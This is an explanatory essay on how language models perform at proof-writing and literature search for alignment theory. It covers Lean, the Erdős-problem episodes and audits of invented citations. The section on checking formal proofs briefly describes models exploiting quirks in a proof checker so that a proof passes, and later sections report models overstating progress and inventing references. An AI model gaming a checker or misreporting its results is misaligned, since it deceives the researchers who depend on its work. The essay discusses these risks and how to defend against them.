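# Can AI models do the proofs and the literature search of alignment research?

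## What alignment theorists do and how a machine's answer is checked

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Much alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, test its behavior and examine its internal workings. Alignment theorists instead use definitions and proofs to work out under which assumptions a system will do what people intend. In agent foundations, a branch of alignment theory, researchers look for mathematical definitions of agency, abstraction, trust and decision. They hope to learn from these definitions what conditions any safe goal-directed system must satisfy and what no system can achieve, so that engineers can later take both into account in their designs.

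Alignment theorists now use language models, the programs behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, to search the literature and to produce novel proofs. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. Literature search means finding existing results that bear on a question, including results stated in another field's vocabulary. A novel proof is a correct proof of a statement that nobody had proved before.

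In March 2026 a research partner of the alignment theorist David Lorell described such a split. While the two were working, Lorell tried to give a model something to do about once a day. The models did best as "Google Search Plus Plus", bringing up known facts that were relevant. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they strung together words that sounded relevant but made no sense. The partner noted two exceptions. Models occasionally completed a conceptually simple but technically dense proof by combining a few known facts, and they very often wrote useful code in the same way.

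In the summer of 2026, another participant followed up by asking whether Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol were any different. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gave 9 July as the date of Sol's public release, days after Anthropic had relaunched Fable 5. The answer was that models had dramatically sped up the pair's coding even before Fable, though with mediocre taste, and were otherwise still mostly a better search engine. The writer of a further reply, who was stress-testing both models, left the question open but found them clearly better at what earlier models already did fairly well.

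This is testimony from a few people about their own problems, with no count of attempts and successes, and the participant who asked about the newer models admitted to having grown lazy about testing them. Both judgements also predate the models of autumn 2026, and later work by Lorell himself gives a reason to revisit them. His *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof, found with the help of models, of a theorem that he and his colleague John Wentworth had once wrongly believed they had proved. Part of the difficulty is that "novel" covers several kinds of work, which require different abilities and which people check in different ways.

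### The steps of theoretical research

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) addresses a question typical of agent foundations. Suppose two agents observe the same environment and make the same predictions, but each explains its observations with its own latent variables, which are hidden quantities such as the temperature behind the readings of several thermometers. When can one agent be certain that its latent variables are a function of the other's? The question matters for alignment because people give instructions in terms of human concepts, and an AI system can follow them only if something inside it corresponds to those concepts. Wentworth and Lorell state conditions that guarantee such a function exists and prove that, without further constraints, no more general conditions would guarantee it.

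A toy example shows the steps of such work. Let X be the result of a fair coin flip, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong one time in ten. The theorist wants a summary V of what X and Y have in common.

Alignment theorists begin by searching for known results. Information theorists have had several definitions of the "common information" of two variables since the 1970s, and an alignment theorist who does not know this literature may spend months rederiving its results. Keyword searches help little because those papers are not about agents or their concepts.

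The theorist then defines what makes a summary good. A good summary V should mediate between X and Y, so that anyone who knows V learns nothing more about Y by seeing X. It should also be redundant, meaning that either variable alone is enough to work out V. Most summaries meet these conditions only approximately, so the theorist measures the errors in bits. The mediation error is I(X;Y|V), the information that X and Y still carry about each other given V. The redundancy error is I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X), the information that V shares with each variable beyond what the other supplies. These choices don't follow from a theorem but depend on research judgement, the ability to tell which definitions, questions and results are worth pursuing.

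Once the terms are defined, the theorist can state a conjecture. A deterministic summary is a fixed function of X and Y, while a random one involves chance. Deterministic summaries are easier to work with because everyone who sees the same data computes the same value. Lorell's theorem compares the total error of the best deterministic summary with that of any random one. A reader of his post proposed a stronger conjecture, that for every random summary there is a deterministic one with no more mediation error and at most C times the redundancy error, where C is the same constant in all cases.

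A sensible theorist looks for a counterexample to a conjecture before trying to prove it. Another reader gave this conjecture to Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, and posted the model's counterexample, remarking that the subject was "above my head". The counterexample uses the coin and its faulty copy. V equals X one time in a hundred, at random, and is blank otherwise. The errors, in bits, are as follows.

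| Summary | Mediation error | Redundancy error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| V (reveals X one time in a hundred) | 0.5257 | 0.0047 | 0.5304 |
| A constant (reveals nothing) | 0.5310 | 0 | 0.5310 |
| X itself | 0 | 0.4690 | 0.4690 |

The constant summary is deterministic and has no redundancy error, but its mediation error is slightly larger than V's, so the conjecture rules it out. Every other deterministic summary has a redundancy error of at least 0.4690 bits. The four possible outcomes (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,0) can be arranged in a ring so that neighbors share a value of X or of Y. A function that is not constant must change its value at least twice around the ring, and each change adds 0.2345 bits to the redundancy error. The smallest redundancy error among the permitted summaries is therefore 100 times V's. If V reveals X one time in a million, the factor is a million, so no constant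 C can work. The reader who had proposed the conjecture agreed that it was false and turned to a weaker version.

It is hard to say which side of the March report's line this falls on. The model refuted a statement about alignment theory that nobody in the discussion had refuted, for a user who could not have found the argument alone. But the case has only four outcomes, and the central device, switching at random between two options, is a standard one that information theorists call time sharing. The model may have only combined known pieces, which the March report had already said models could sometimes do.

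The example does not refute the version with summed errors, because X itself beats V by that measure, as the last column of the table shows. If such attempts to find a counterexample fail, the statement is a candidate for proof. A search for counterexamples covers only the pairs of variables that someone tries, whereas a proof has to cover every possible pair, and somebody then has to check it.

The last step is to work out what the theorem implies about real systems. Wentworth and Lorell's result concerns Bayesian agents, which hold probabilities and update them by the rules of probability theory, and it assumes that the two agents already agree in their predictions. Researchers would have to measure whether a trained neural network comes close enough to this picture. A flawless proof would not settle the dispute over whether agent foundations has ever connected its idealized models to actual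 systems. Critics doubt that it has, and at least one practitioner replies that the purpose of the theory is to make predictions about current and near-future systems.

### Informal and formal proof

Mathematicians write most of their proofs informally, in ordinary mathematical prose. An informal proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and other people check it by reading. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a program can check. The program that does this is a proof assistant, and the one that matters most for recent work with AI is Lean, which uses a single language for software and for proofs. A small theorem in Lean looks like this:

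```lean
theorem next_is_odd (n : Nat) (h : n % 2 = 0) : (n + 1) % 2 = 1 := by
  omega
```

The first line is the statement that, for every natural number n, if n leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2, then n + 1 leaves remainder 1. The proof comes after `:=`. Here it is one word, `omega`, which calls a tactic (a routine that constructs proofs) for whole-number arithmetic.

The tactic has to produce a complete proof, which a separate program called the kernel then checks. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a handbook, describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check that they are correct. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a 2026 university course, puts its size at a couple of thousand lines of code. This design makes Lean useful for machine-written proofs, because the kernel should reject a bad proof even when it comes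 from an unreliable tactic or language model.

An author who does not yet have a proof can write `sorry` in place of `omega`. Lean then accepts the theorem provisionally and prints a warning. In long projects, this lets an author lay out the main argument first and fill the gaps later, but a theorem that depends on any `sorry` is not yet proved.

Internally, `sorry` is an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Users can add axioms of their own, and Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual, warns that a false axiom can prove anything at all. Two lines are enough to make 7 an even number:

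```lean
axiom bad_assumption : False
theorem seven_is_even : 7 % 2 = 0 := bad_assumption.elim
```

The first line assumes a falsehood, and any statement follows from a falsehood, including that 7 is divisible by 2. The kernel accepts the proof because the second line does follow from the first. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, but the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean depends on at most three axioms, so any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. One of the three treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third governs how Lean builds new objects by treating related ones as equal.

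Most people who write proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics. Mathlib held 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions in July 2026, according to the university lecture, and a new proof can use any of them without redoing the work. This helps alignment theorists when their work uses standard probability or analysis. They generally have to write the definitions for their own concepts, such as the natural latent, and far fewer people have read those definitions than Mathlib's.

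Language models can also translate informal definitions, statements and proofs into a formal language, which is called autoformalization. The lecture divides this into two tasks that people often lump together: translating a statement, and finding a proof of a fixed formal statement. The hard part of translating a statement is capturing what the mathematician meant. Finding a proof is mainly a search problem, and the model gets constant feedback as it searches. It proposes a step, Lean returns either the remaining goal or an error message, and the model tries again. Hallucination, fluent output that is false or refers to nothing, does little harm in this search because Lean rejects any step that does not follow, but Lean can't check whether a translated statement matches what the mathematician meant.

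### What each check costs and what it misses

When a model supplies a reference, a theorist can look it up in minutes if the work exists and is accessible. This shows only that the paper exists. The theorist still has to find the theorem in it and compare its assumptions with those of the problem at hand, which can take an afternoon if the notation is unfamiliar. A model's claim that no relevant result exists is much harder to check, because a second search may find one, but no number of empty searches proves that there is none.

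Counterexamples are the easiest answers to verify. Anyone who knows the definition of mutual information can confirm the table above with a calculator, and the argument about the ring takes a few more minutes. The check works whether or not the person who supplied the example understood it. But it may not show how much of the idea survives, because a counterexample refutes the exact statement and perhaps no similar ones. Opus 5 pointed out that in its own construction, the factor no longer grows without limit if the conjecture allows even a little slack in the mediation error. With a slack of 0.01 bits, the factor stays below about 54 for the coin and its faulty copy. That may be why the reader who proposed the conjecture weakened it instead of dropping it.

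A specialist may need hours to check a short informal proof and months to check a long one, and even careful readers, including the people who wrote the proof, miss errors. Errors in a model's proof can be harder to spot because the model can present a gap in the same confident prose as a valid step. One reader of Lorell's post had spent about two weeks, alongside other work, prompting Fable to prove a similar result. When Fable reported a proof, the reader did not trust it and pushed for a formal version, then gave up after another week. By then the model had found and repaired flaws dozens of times, and the reader could no longer tell how much of the argument was valid.

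Having another model do the reading takes less effort. Someone in the same discussion had Sol and an Opus model examine Lorell's Lean files for tricks, and they reported none. Someone replied with the concern that a model reading another model's text may start reasoning as the writer did and so make the same mistakes. Nobody tested this, but it is a reason not to count a second model as a fully independent reader.

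Formal proofs move most of the labor to the machine. Running the checker is quick. One independent checker gets through all of Mathlib in 36.8 minutes, according to Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, a page of test results. Producing the formal proof takes more effort. How much more checking a finished proof needs depends on its source. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to deceive. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious as a precaution, because a model pushed to make a proof pass may exploit a quirk of the software even if nobody intended it to. Rute (2025), advising people who believe an AI has proved something for them, wrote that such exploits had been rare so far but could become more common. Rute also warned that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

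According to the manual, an honest proof needs no further checking if Lean reports success and `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual. For a possibly malicious proof, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The person who wants the theorem writes a file that contains the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the other party, human or machine, submits a solution. Comparator builds the solution in an isolated environment, checks that its statement and all underlying definitions match the original exactly, and rejects any axiom that the first file did not permit. In its strictest mode, it also runs the proof through several kernels written by different programmers, since these are unlikely to contain the same bug. Carneiro (2024) wrote the first complete alternative to Lean's own kernel, and it runs 20 to 50 percent slower.

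A proof checker can still accept a false theorem, though this is unlikely. In July 2026 the Lean developers fixed a flaw that allowed a deliberately deceptive program to make the kernel accept a false theorem, even under comparator. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the independent checker nanoda had a different flaw, and a single proof could exploit both. Both flaws now have fixes. For a proof that nobody designed to deceive, this risk is much smaller than the risk of a mistake in the theorem's statement.

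No version of the checker can detect an unfaithful formalization, a formal statement that does not say what its author meant. Someone has to read the statement and every definition it uses, which is much less work than reading the proof but requires knowledge of both Lean and the subject. Lorell's theorem received an unusually good check of this kind. Before Lorell's post appeared, another researcher had written the same conjecture in Lean by hand, without AI. That researcher then connected Lorell's proof to the handwritten statement with a small amount of extra code and ran comparator on the result, which required no trust in any model's output.

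Even then, nobody had to understand why the theorem is true. Lorell declined to write the proof in prose and had not examined its internals very carefully, which he considered both a drawback and an advantage of working in Lean.

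## The Erdős problems: known results mistaken for new proofs

Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. That requires a literature search, and much of the best evidence on how well models do this comes from a public list of problems in general mathematics. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 of them as open.

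### The announcement of October 2025

In the autumn of 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician, and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, asked GPT-5 to look for solutions to every problem that Bloom's site marked as open. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Sawhney and Sellke, 2025), each prompt contained a link to the problem or a screenshot of it, and an instruction to search the internet for a solution or partial progress even though the site called the problem open. The model found published solutions to ten problems.

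Sellke's announcement described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references Bloom didn't know about that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

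A problem listed as "open" on Bloom's site may already have been solved. The Decoder reported that the label means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. Sawhney and Sellke say that, in practice, it means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 before he came across a paper that solved it, under the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

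The newspaper column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) undersells the finds as much as Weil oversold them when it concludes that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". Problem 339, the first success, comes from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer. GPT-5 Pro found the answer on the first query, from a screenshot.

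Problem 515 was harder to find because the solution uses different vocabulary. Erdős asked whether, for an entire function f (one that is smooth everywhere on the complex plane), there is a path to infinity along which the integral of every negative power of |f| is finite. The paper that settles this is about integrals of e^(−F), where F is a "subharmonic" function, and doesn't mention Erdős or the problem. Its general theorem covers the question because the logarithm of |f| is subharmonic. But the logarithm goes to minus infinity wherever f is zero, so the theorem applies only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows such points. Sawhney and Sellke had to read the paper closely to confirm that it does, and the model helped by pointing to the relevant passages.

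In two other cases, GPT-5 also did some mathematics or translation. For problem 750, it found a theorem about a slightly different question and added a short argument that derives a partial answer from it. The solution to problem 1043 is in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the argument for it is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

Sawhney and Sellke found the references generally accurate and easy to verify. They saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a correct one, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. The finds kept people from working on questions that someone had already answered, but they were not evidence that the model could answer such questions itself.

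The same mistake happened again within three months. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and a friend, Liam Price, had been giving batches of the problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Barreto posted a solution to problem 333 and described it as, to the best of their knowledge, the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto, who had now made this mistake twice, asked the site's members to put more effort into literature search.

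### Seven hundred problems, four new answers

By then a team led by Google DeepMind had already found the 1977 paper, in a study that shows how often this happens. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that the site marked as open in early December 2025. Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and its built-in verifier, a language model that also worked in prose, passed 212 of them as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them from outside the relevant specialties, cut these to 27 candidates. Specialists then examined the candidates closely and consulted outside experts when they were unsure whether a result was new.

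The team could not classify 12 of the 212 answers, sometimes because the question was open-ended. The other 200 divide as follows.

| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading of the question that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and already in the literature | 9 | 4.5% |
| Correct, and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

The verifier had passed all 200, so its approval was right less than a third of the time. The mathematicians did not have time to grade the 488 answers it rejected, so nobody knows how many of those were correct. The four new answers cover 0.6 percent of the 700 problems.

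Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved the wrong problem, usually because a term was ambiguous. Nobody had given Aletheia the conventions on Bloom's site, so it took "convolution", for example, in one standard sense when the problem used another. Other statements had lost a condition in transcription, which made them too easy. For problem 75, the site had copied Erdős's words correctly, but Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper. The team learned this only by asking outside experts. These errors are the prose equivalent of an unfaithful formalization. Alignment theorists should expect more of them, since few people have read their definitions.

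That leaves 13 answers to the intended questions, nine of which (69 percent) were already in the literature. In five of the nine, Aletheia cited the existing solution. In the other four, it produced a proof, and people later found an older one.

Problem 397 shows how little correctness has to do with novelty. Write C(m) for the central binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Erdős and a coauthor asked whether only finitely many products of distinct values C(m) equal a product of other such values. Aletheia answered no, with a formula that gives a solution for every whole number k from 3 upward:

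C(k) · C(2k−2) · C(8k²−8k+2) = C(k−1) · C(2k) · C(8k²−8k+1)

For k = 3, the equation is C(3) · C(4) · C(50) = C(2) · C(6) · C(49). The first two factors are 20 and 70 on the left and 6 and 924 on the right, and C(50) is exactly 3.96 times C(49). Both 20 × 70 × 3.96 and 6 × 924 equal 5,544, so the equation holds. The general case takes a few lines of algebra. Users of GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes Lean proofs, later found the same counterexample independently. Nobody noticed until afterwards that the problem was essentially a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, which one forum user had dismissed as "too easy".

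The older solutions were in places where few people would look. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. The construction for problem 935 matched one that Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, had posted in November 2025 as a comment on a different problem.

Feng and colleagues spent longer on these searches than on any other step. At one stage they counted nine new solutions. The number fell as they searched further, again when they circulated the results privately, and once more after publication, when van Doorn recognized the construction. Each reduction came from finding earlier work, not from an error in the mathematics. Among later summaries, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November 2026) gives the current figure of four, while the survey *From Solvers to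 Research* (2026) gives the earlier split of five new solutions and eight known ones.

The team's own experts judged that none of the four deserved a research paper by itself, and that some were no harder than student exercises for someone who knew the literature. The best, on problem 1051, led to a more general theorem that people and models worked out together. These results come from a December 2025 agent. In May 2026, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, and OpenAI announced a solution to the much more important unit distance problem. Stronger provers produce more correct proofs, but someone still has to check whether each one is new.

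### How a model searches

A model that absorbed a published result in training can use it without searching, and the danger is that it will give the proof without the source. Computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe such a case in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. They asked GPT-5 about codes, which are sets of bit strings that satisfy a list of parity checks. They wanted to know how many checks it takes to exclude every string that represents a clique, a group of mutually connected points, in a network of n points. After several false arguments, one of which cited an invented forum exchange, the model proved that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction that needs only that many and believed they had settled a question that had interested them for years.

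Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, and GPT-5's proof was the same as his. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro, in a fresh session, what was known about the question, its reply named Alon's paper. This is one case, but asking for the literature separately from the proof is an easy precaution.

Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". They checked Aletheia's logs to make sure it had not looked up the four solutions it appeared to rediscover, but the logs can't show whether it remembered them from training. On problem 1089, Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper but repeatedly mentioned its sequel, and the team thought it very likely that Aletheia was recalling earlier work without acknowledging it. Problem 935 is more clearly a rediscovery, because van Doorn's comment appeared after the model's training cutoff.

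An agent's web search is easier to trace. The model writes a query, reads the results, follows references and tries again. This method produced the ten finds of October 2025. Its main advantage over a search engine is that the user can paste in a statement instead of guessing the right phrase.

A model's literature search can also connect fields. The mathematician Nikita Zhivotovskiy and four colleagues had proved that a limited number of points in a convex set are enough to match every other point, coordinate by coordinate, up to a constant factor. They did not know who else might be interested in it. Given the unpublished theorem and asked for similar known results, GPT-5 replied after about eight minutes that their "ratio cover" was essentially the "approximate Pareto set" of multiobjective optimization, where engineers look for a short list of designs that nearly matches every possible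 trade-off. The paper it cited, from 2000, looked so unrelated that Zhivotovskiy thought a reader might take it for a hallucination. Working through the proof confirmed the connection, which led the group to extend their theorem.

Ordinary search tools retrieve whole papers, but a mathematician often needs just one lemma. In *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) built an index of 9.2 million individual theorems, lemmas, propositions and corollaries, almost all from the preprint server arXiv. A language model wrote a short description of each in plain English, which they call a slogan. An embedding model then converted each slogan into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The system converts a user's question in the same way and returns the statements whose numbers are closest. A query takes about three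 seconds, and the index cost around $6,000 to build.

Much of the system's accuracy comes from the slogans. With one small embedding model, indexing slogans instead of the raw mathematical notation raised the share of test queries with the right theorem among the first 20 results from 9.0 percent to 25.2 percent. Notation varies from author to author, and people tend to ask their questions in words.

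For the test, three research mathematicians wrote 111 queries from memory, each describing a theorem they knew, without seeing the slogans. The full system placed the right theorem in its first 20 results 45.0 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for ChatGPT 5.2 with web search and 27.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When finding the right paper was enough, the system scored 56.8 percent and Google 37.8 percent. Adding a step that re-sorts the results raised the system's score for papers to 63.1 percent. The best of these tools still missed more than half of the theorems, and a theorist who is only guessing that a result exists would probably describe it less well than mathematicians who already knew it.

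### How many relevant papers the tools miss

It is hard to measure what a search has missed, because nobody has a complete list of what it should have found. Researchers often use a published paper's bibliography as the answer key. *TaxoBench* (2026) reports that the best of seven "deep research" agents, which read and search over many steps, found only 20.9 percent of the papers that experts had cited. Three newer agents reached at most 25.1 percent, mainly by listing more papers. But *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) points out that authors also cite papers for reasons unrelated to the topic, such as crediting software, and an agent that skips those has missed nothing important.

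The best measurement of 2026 avoids this problem by asking the researchers. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 184 lead authors of 207 recent computer science papers. These researchers approved 894 research questions, worded as they stood before the key findings, and judged which earlier papers had advanced the project or could have done so. Each system then searched 191,000 papers, all older than the project.

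The best embedding search placed 48 percent of the useful papers in its first 20 results. Agents that could run an unlimited number of embedding searches did no better, at 42 percent. Kim and colleagues built those agents on older models, GPT-4.1 and o3, because the models' training ended before any of the 207 papers appeared. An agent built on Claude Fable 5.1 reached 51 percent, but that model's training data may have included the finished papers.

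The true share may be lower still. The authors judged only papers that they had cited or that a search tool had suggested, so a useful paper that both had overlooked does not count as a miss. But the task is harder than checking whether someone has proved a given theorem, since a paper can inspire a project without resembling it. The useful papers were no more similar to the questions than the related papers that the authors rejected. Encouragingly, the search tools also suggested useful papers that the authors had not cited. On the narrower questions, these made up about 44 percent of the papers that the authors marked as useful.

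In *Re²Math*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 200 published proofs and cut each off just before it relied on a theorem from elsewhere. A model had to find a source and a statement that would justify the next step, and any adequate theorem counted, not only the one the original author had used. The best model succeeded in 14 cases (7.0 percent). The models searched through a shared, restricted interface instead of browsing freely, which may have held them back. Still, they found genuine statements in genuine sources much more often than they found ones that justified the step. Checking whether a statement does so took people a careful reading in the case of problem 515, and someone who skips that check can end up with a false proof that cites a genuine theorem.

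### Why a claim of novelty stays weak

A theorist can check a reference by opening the paper, but has no similar way to check a search that finds nothing. The value of an empty search depends on how likely the search was to find an existing result, and the measurements above give a rough estimate of that. Suppose a theorist thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone has already proved a lemma, and uses a tool that finds existing theorems 45 percent of the time. If the tool finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to (0.5 × 0.55) / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5), or about 35 percent, which is still too high for the theorist to announce a new result.

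A second search with the same hit rate would lower the figure to about 23 percent if the two tools missed different papers, but they often miss the same ones. The agents in *ScholarCatalyst* gained nothing from repeated queries because every query went through a similarity-based search. *ScholarQuest* (2026) reports 20 queries, out of 1,111, for which three agents all failed to find a single relevant paper, although each looked through hundreds of candidates on average. A useful second search therefore has to work differently from the first, perhaps by restating the lemma in another field's terms or asking someone who works in that field.

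After October 2025, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began reporting failed literature searches on the problem pages. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that the solution is probably not in the published literature. The report is more useful if it records which tools and terms the searcher tried, because the next person can then try something else. Few tests measure how reliable such reports are. In the relevant part of the benchmark AutoResearchBench, 60 of the 600 questions have no correct answer, so for those an agent should report that it found nothing. But the audit *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) examined only the other 540.

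Access to the web makes it harder still to tell a new proof from an old one. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave seven agents 40 research problems that people or AI systems had solved during 2026, and required proofs that Lean would accept. Without the web, no agent solved more than seven problems, whereas the best agent with web access solved 27, nearly always after fetching the published solution. The researchers could see what the agents had opened, but a user who receives only the finished Lean file cannot tell whether the proof was copied, because Lean accepts copied and original proofs alike.

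People rediscover old results too. Alexander and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 withdrawn preprints, 2.5 percent of which were withdrawn because the result was already known. Feng and colleagues still consider it very unusual for human work to be redundant as often as the AI solutions to Erdős problems have been. They suggest that the solutions are so simple that a human who found one might never have published it, or might have left it as a special case of a more general theorem. The same could be true of some lemmas in agent foundations. A specialist in information theory might consider one a routine exercise, and it might have been published only as a remark in a paper about something else.

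In January 2026 Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Barreto, who is also an author of the DeepMind study, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones. The proof counts as novel, but it only shows that the model could adapt an existing method, not that it could invent one.

For many purposes, an alignment theorist can use a lemma with a sound proof whether or not it is new. Overlooking an earlier proof wastes some time and leaves its author uncredited. Novelty matters more when someone cites the lemma as evidence that models can do original theoretical work. The number of results reported as new is at best an upper bound on the number that are new, as Feng and colleagues say of their own count.

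Alignment theory has no public record comparable to the Erdős list. Lorell's research partner found models useful mainly as a search engine, but did not name a theorem, a prompt or a paper in *ai for agent foundations etc*. We looked for a published case in which a model found a specific known theorem for an alignment theorist and someone documented the search. We found none, but such finds may well go unrecorded because they feel too ordinary to write up. The closest documented parallel is Zhivotovskiy's, where the researchers had their own definition and the model matched it to one that another field knew by a different name.

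## Invented references in research papers

Sawhney and Sellke opened the papers that GPT-5 had found and confirmed that they existed. Many authors skip this step. Auditors have since found references to nonexistent papers in work accepted at machine-learning conferences and in work posted on arXiv. Invented references should be among the easiest hallucinations to catch, so the audits give alignment theorists a rough idea of how well ordinary reading catches a model's errors, including those that take an afternoon to check.

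### What the audits found

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined the 17,842 papers that three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, published in 2024 and 2025. Software extracted 741,656 references from the PDFs and compared the titles of those that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue with several databases. Where no title matched closely, a person searched for the work. The team called a reference invented if the search found nothing, or if at least two important details, such as the title and the authors, matched no reliable source. The number of papers with invented references rose from 20 (0.28 percent) in 2024 to 275 (2.6 percent) in 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the share was 3.7 percent. The true numbers are probably higher, since the software skipped most references to other venues.

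ACL ran its own automated check of references before it published its 2026 proceedings, and senior organizers reviewed every reference it flagged. They rejected more than 100 already accepted papers. The conference later required these papers to go through the normal resubmission process.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) audited accepted papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and from USENIX Security. Their tool, RefChecker, looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for those it cannot find. A reference failed only if the work did not exist or its author list was substantially wrong. Usually less than 1 percent of references failed, but about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 had at least two likely fakes. A detection company had found fabrications in only about 1 percent of NeurIPS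 papers, a count repeated in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). The higher figure depends on how often RefChecker raises false alarms, and a test described below suggests that it can do so often.

The NeurIPS board told Fortune (2026) that it was monitoring the use of language models and had instructed its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations. ICLR acted earlier in the process. According to ICLR (2026), the organizers ran an automated check on the 19,525 submissions to that year's conference. The check produced many false alarms, for example when an author had translated the foreign title of a real paper into English, so at least three people reviewed each flagged submission. The organizers rejected every submission with a confirmed fake reference, subject to appeal.

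The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references from arXiv and three other collections. The team searched for each title in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Some genuine references always fail such a search, so they measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before ChatGPT. In August 2025 the excess on arXiv was 0.39 percent of references, or about 3,350. This method estimates a total without identifying individual fakes, and the team warns that it may miss some in heavily mathematical papers. They also estimate that 78.8 percent of nonexistent references get past arXiv's moderators.

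In 2026, arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked model output. Its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as hallucinated references.

Audits for invented references can also be wrong. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) reported in January that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader's question, İlter published a second audit in November. Most of the supposed fakes were genuine references that the software had garbled while extracting text from PDFs, and none was fabricated. İlter then read the bibliographies from the authors' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent. Eleven of them were in two papers. Nine of the 13 were in the 16 papers from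 which the first audit had extracted no citations.

### How a model invents a reference

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, each chosen as a likely continuation of the text so far. The details of a famous paper appear many times in the training data, so the most likely continuation is usually correct. For an obscure paper, or one that would be convenient but does not exist, the model can only use general patterns, such as how titles in the field sound, who publishes there and in which journals. Each detail can be plausible by itself, but without search, the process includes no check that a paper with that combination of details exists.

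In one of Sakai and colleagues' examples, a paper in the main program of EMNLP 2025 cites Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black for "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback", in volume 10 of a leading language-processing journal, 2022. The cited paper does not exist, and the link in the reference leads to an unrelated one. The journal is real, though, its tenth volume appeared in 2022, and the names belong to people who work on language technology.

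Invented references differ statistically from genuine ones. Zhao and colleagues report that real people named as authors in invented references have on average 68.8 percent more publications than the authors in comparable genuine references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations from ten models, reports that fabricated citations list fewer authors than genuine ones. It also reports that the share of accurate citations rises from 16.5 to 95.6 percent when three or more models agree. This makes sense because models that have learned the same real paper will agree on it, but are less likely to invent the same fake one. However, models tend to use the same names for invented people. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes nonexistent researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen.

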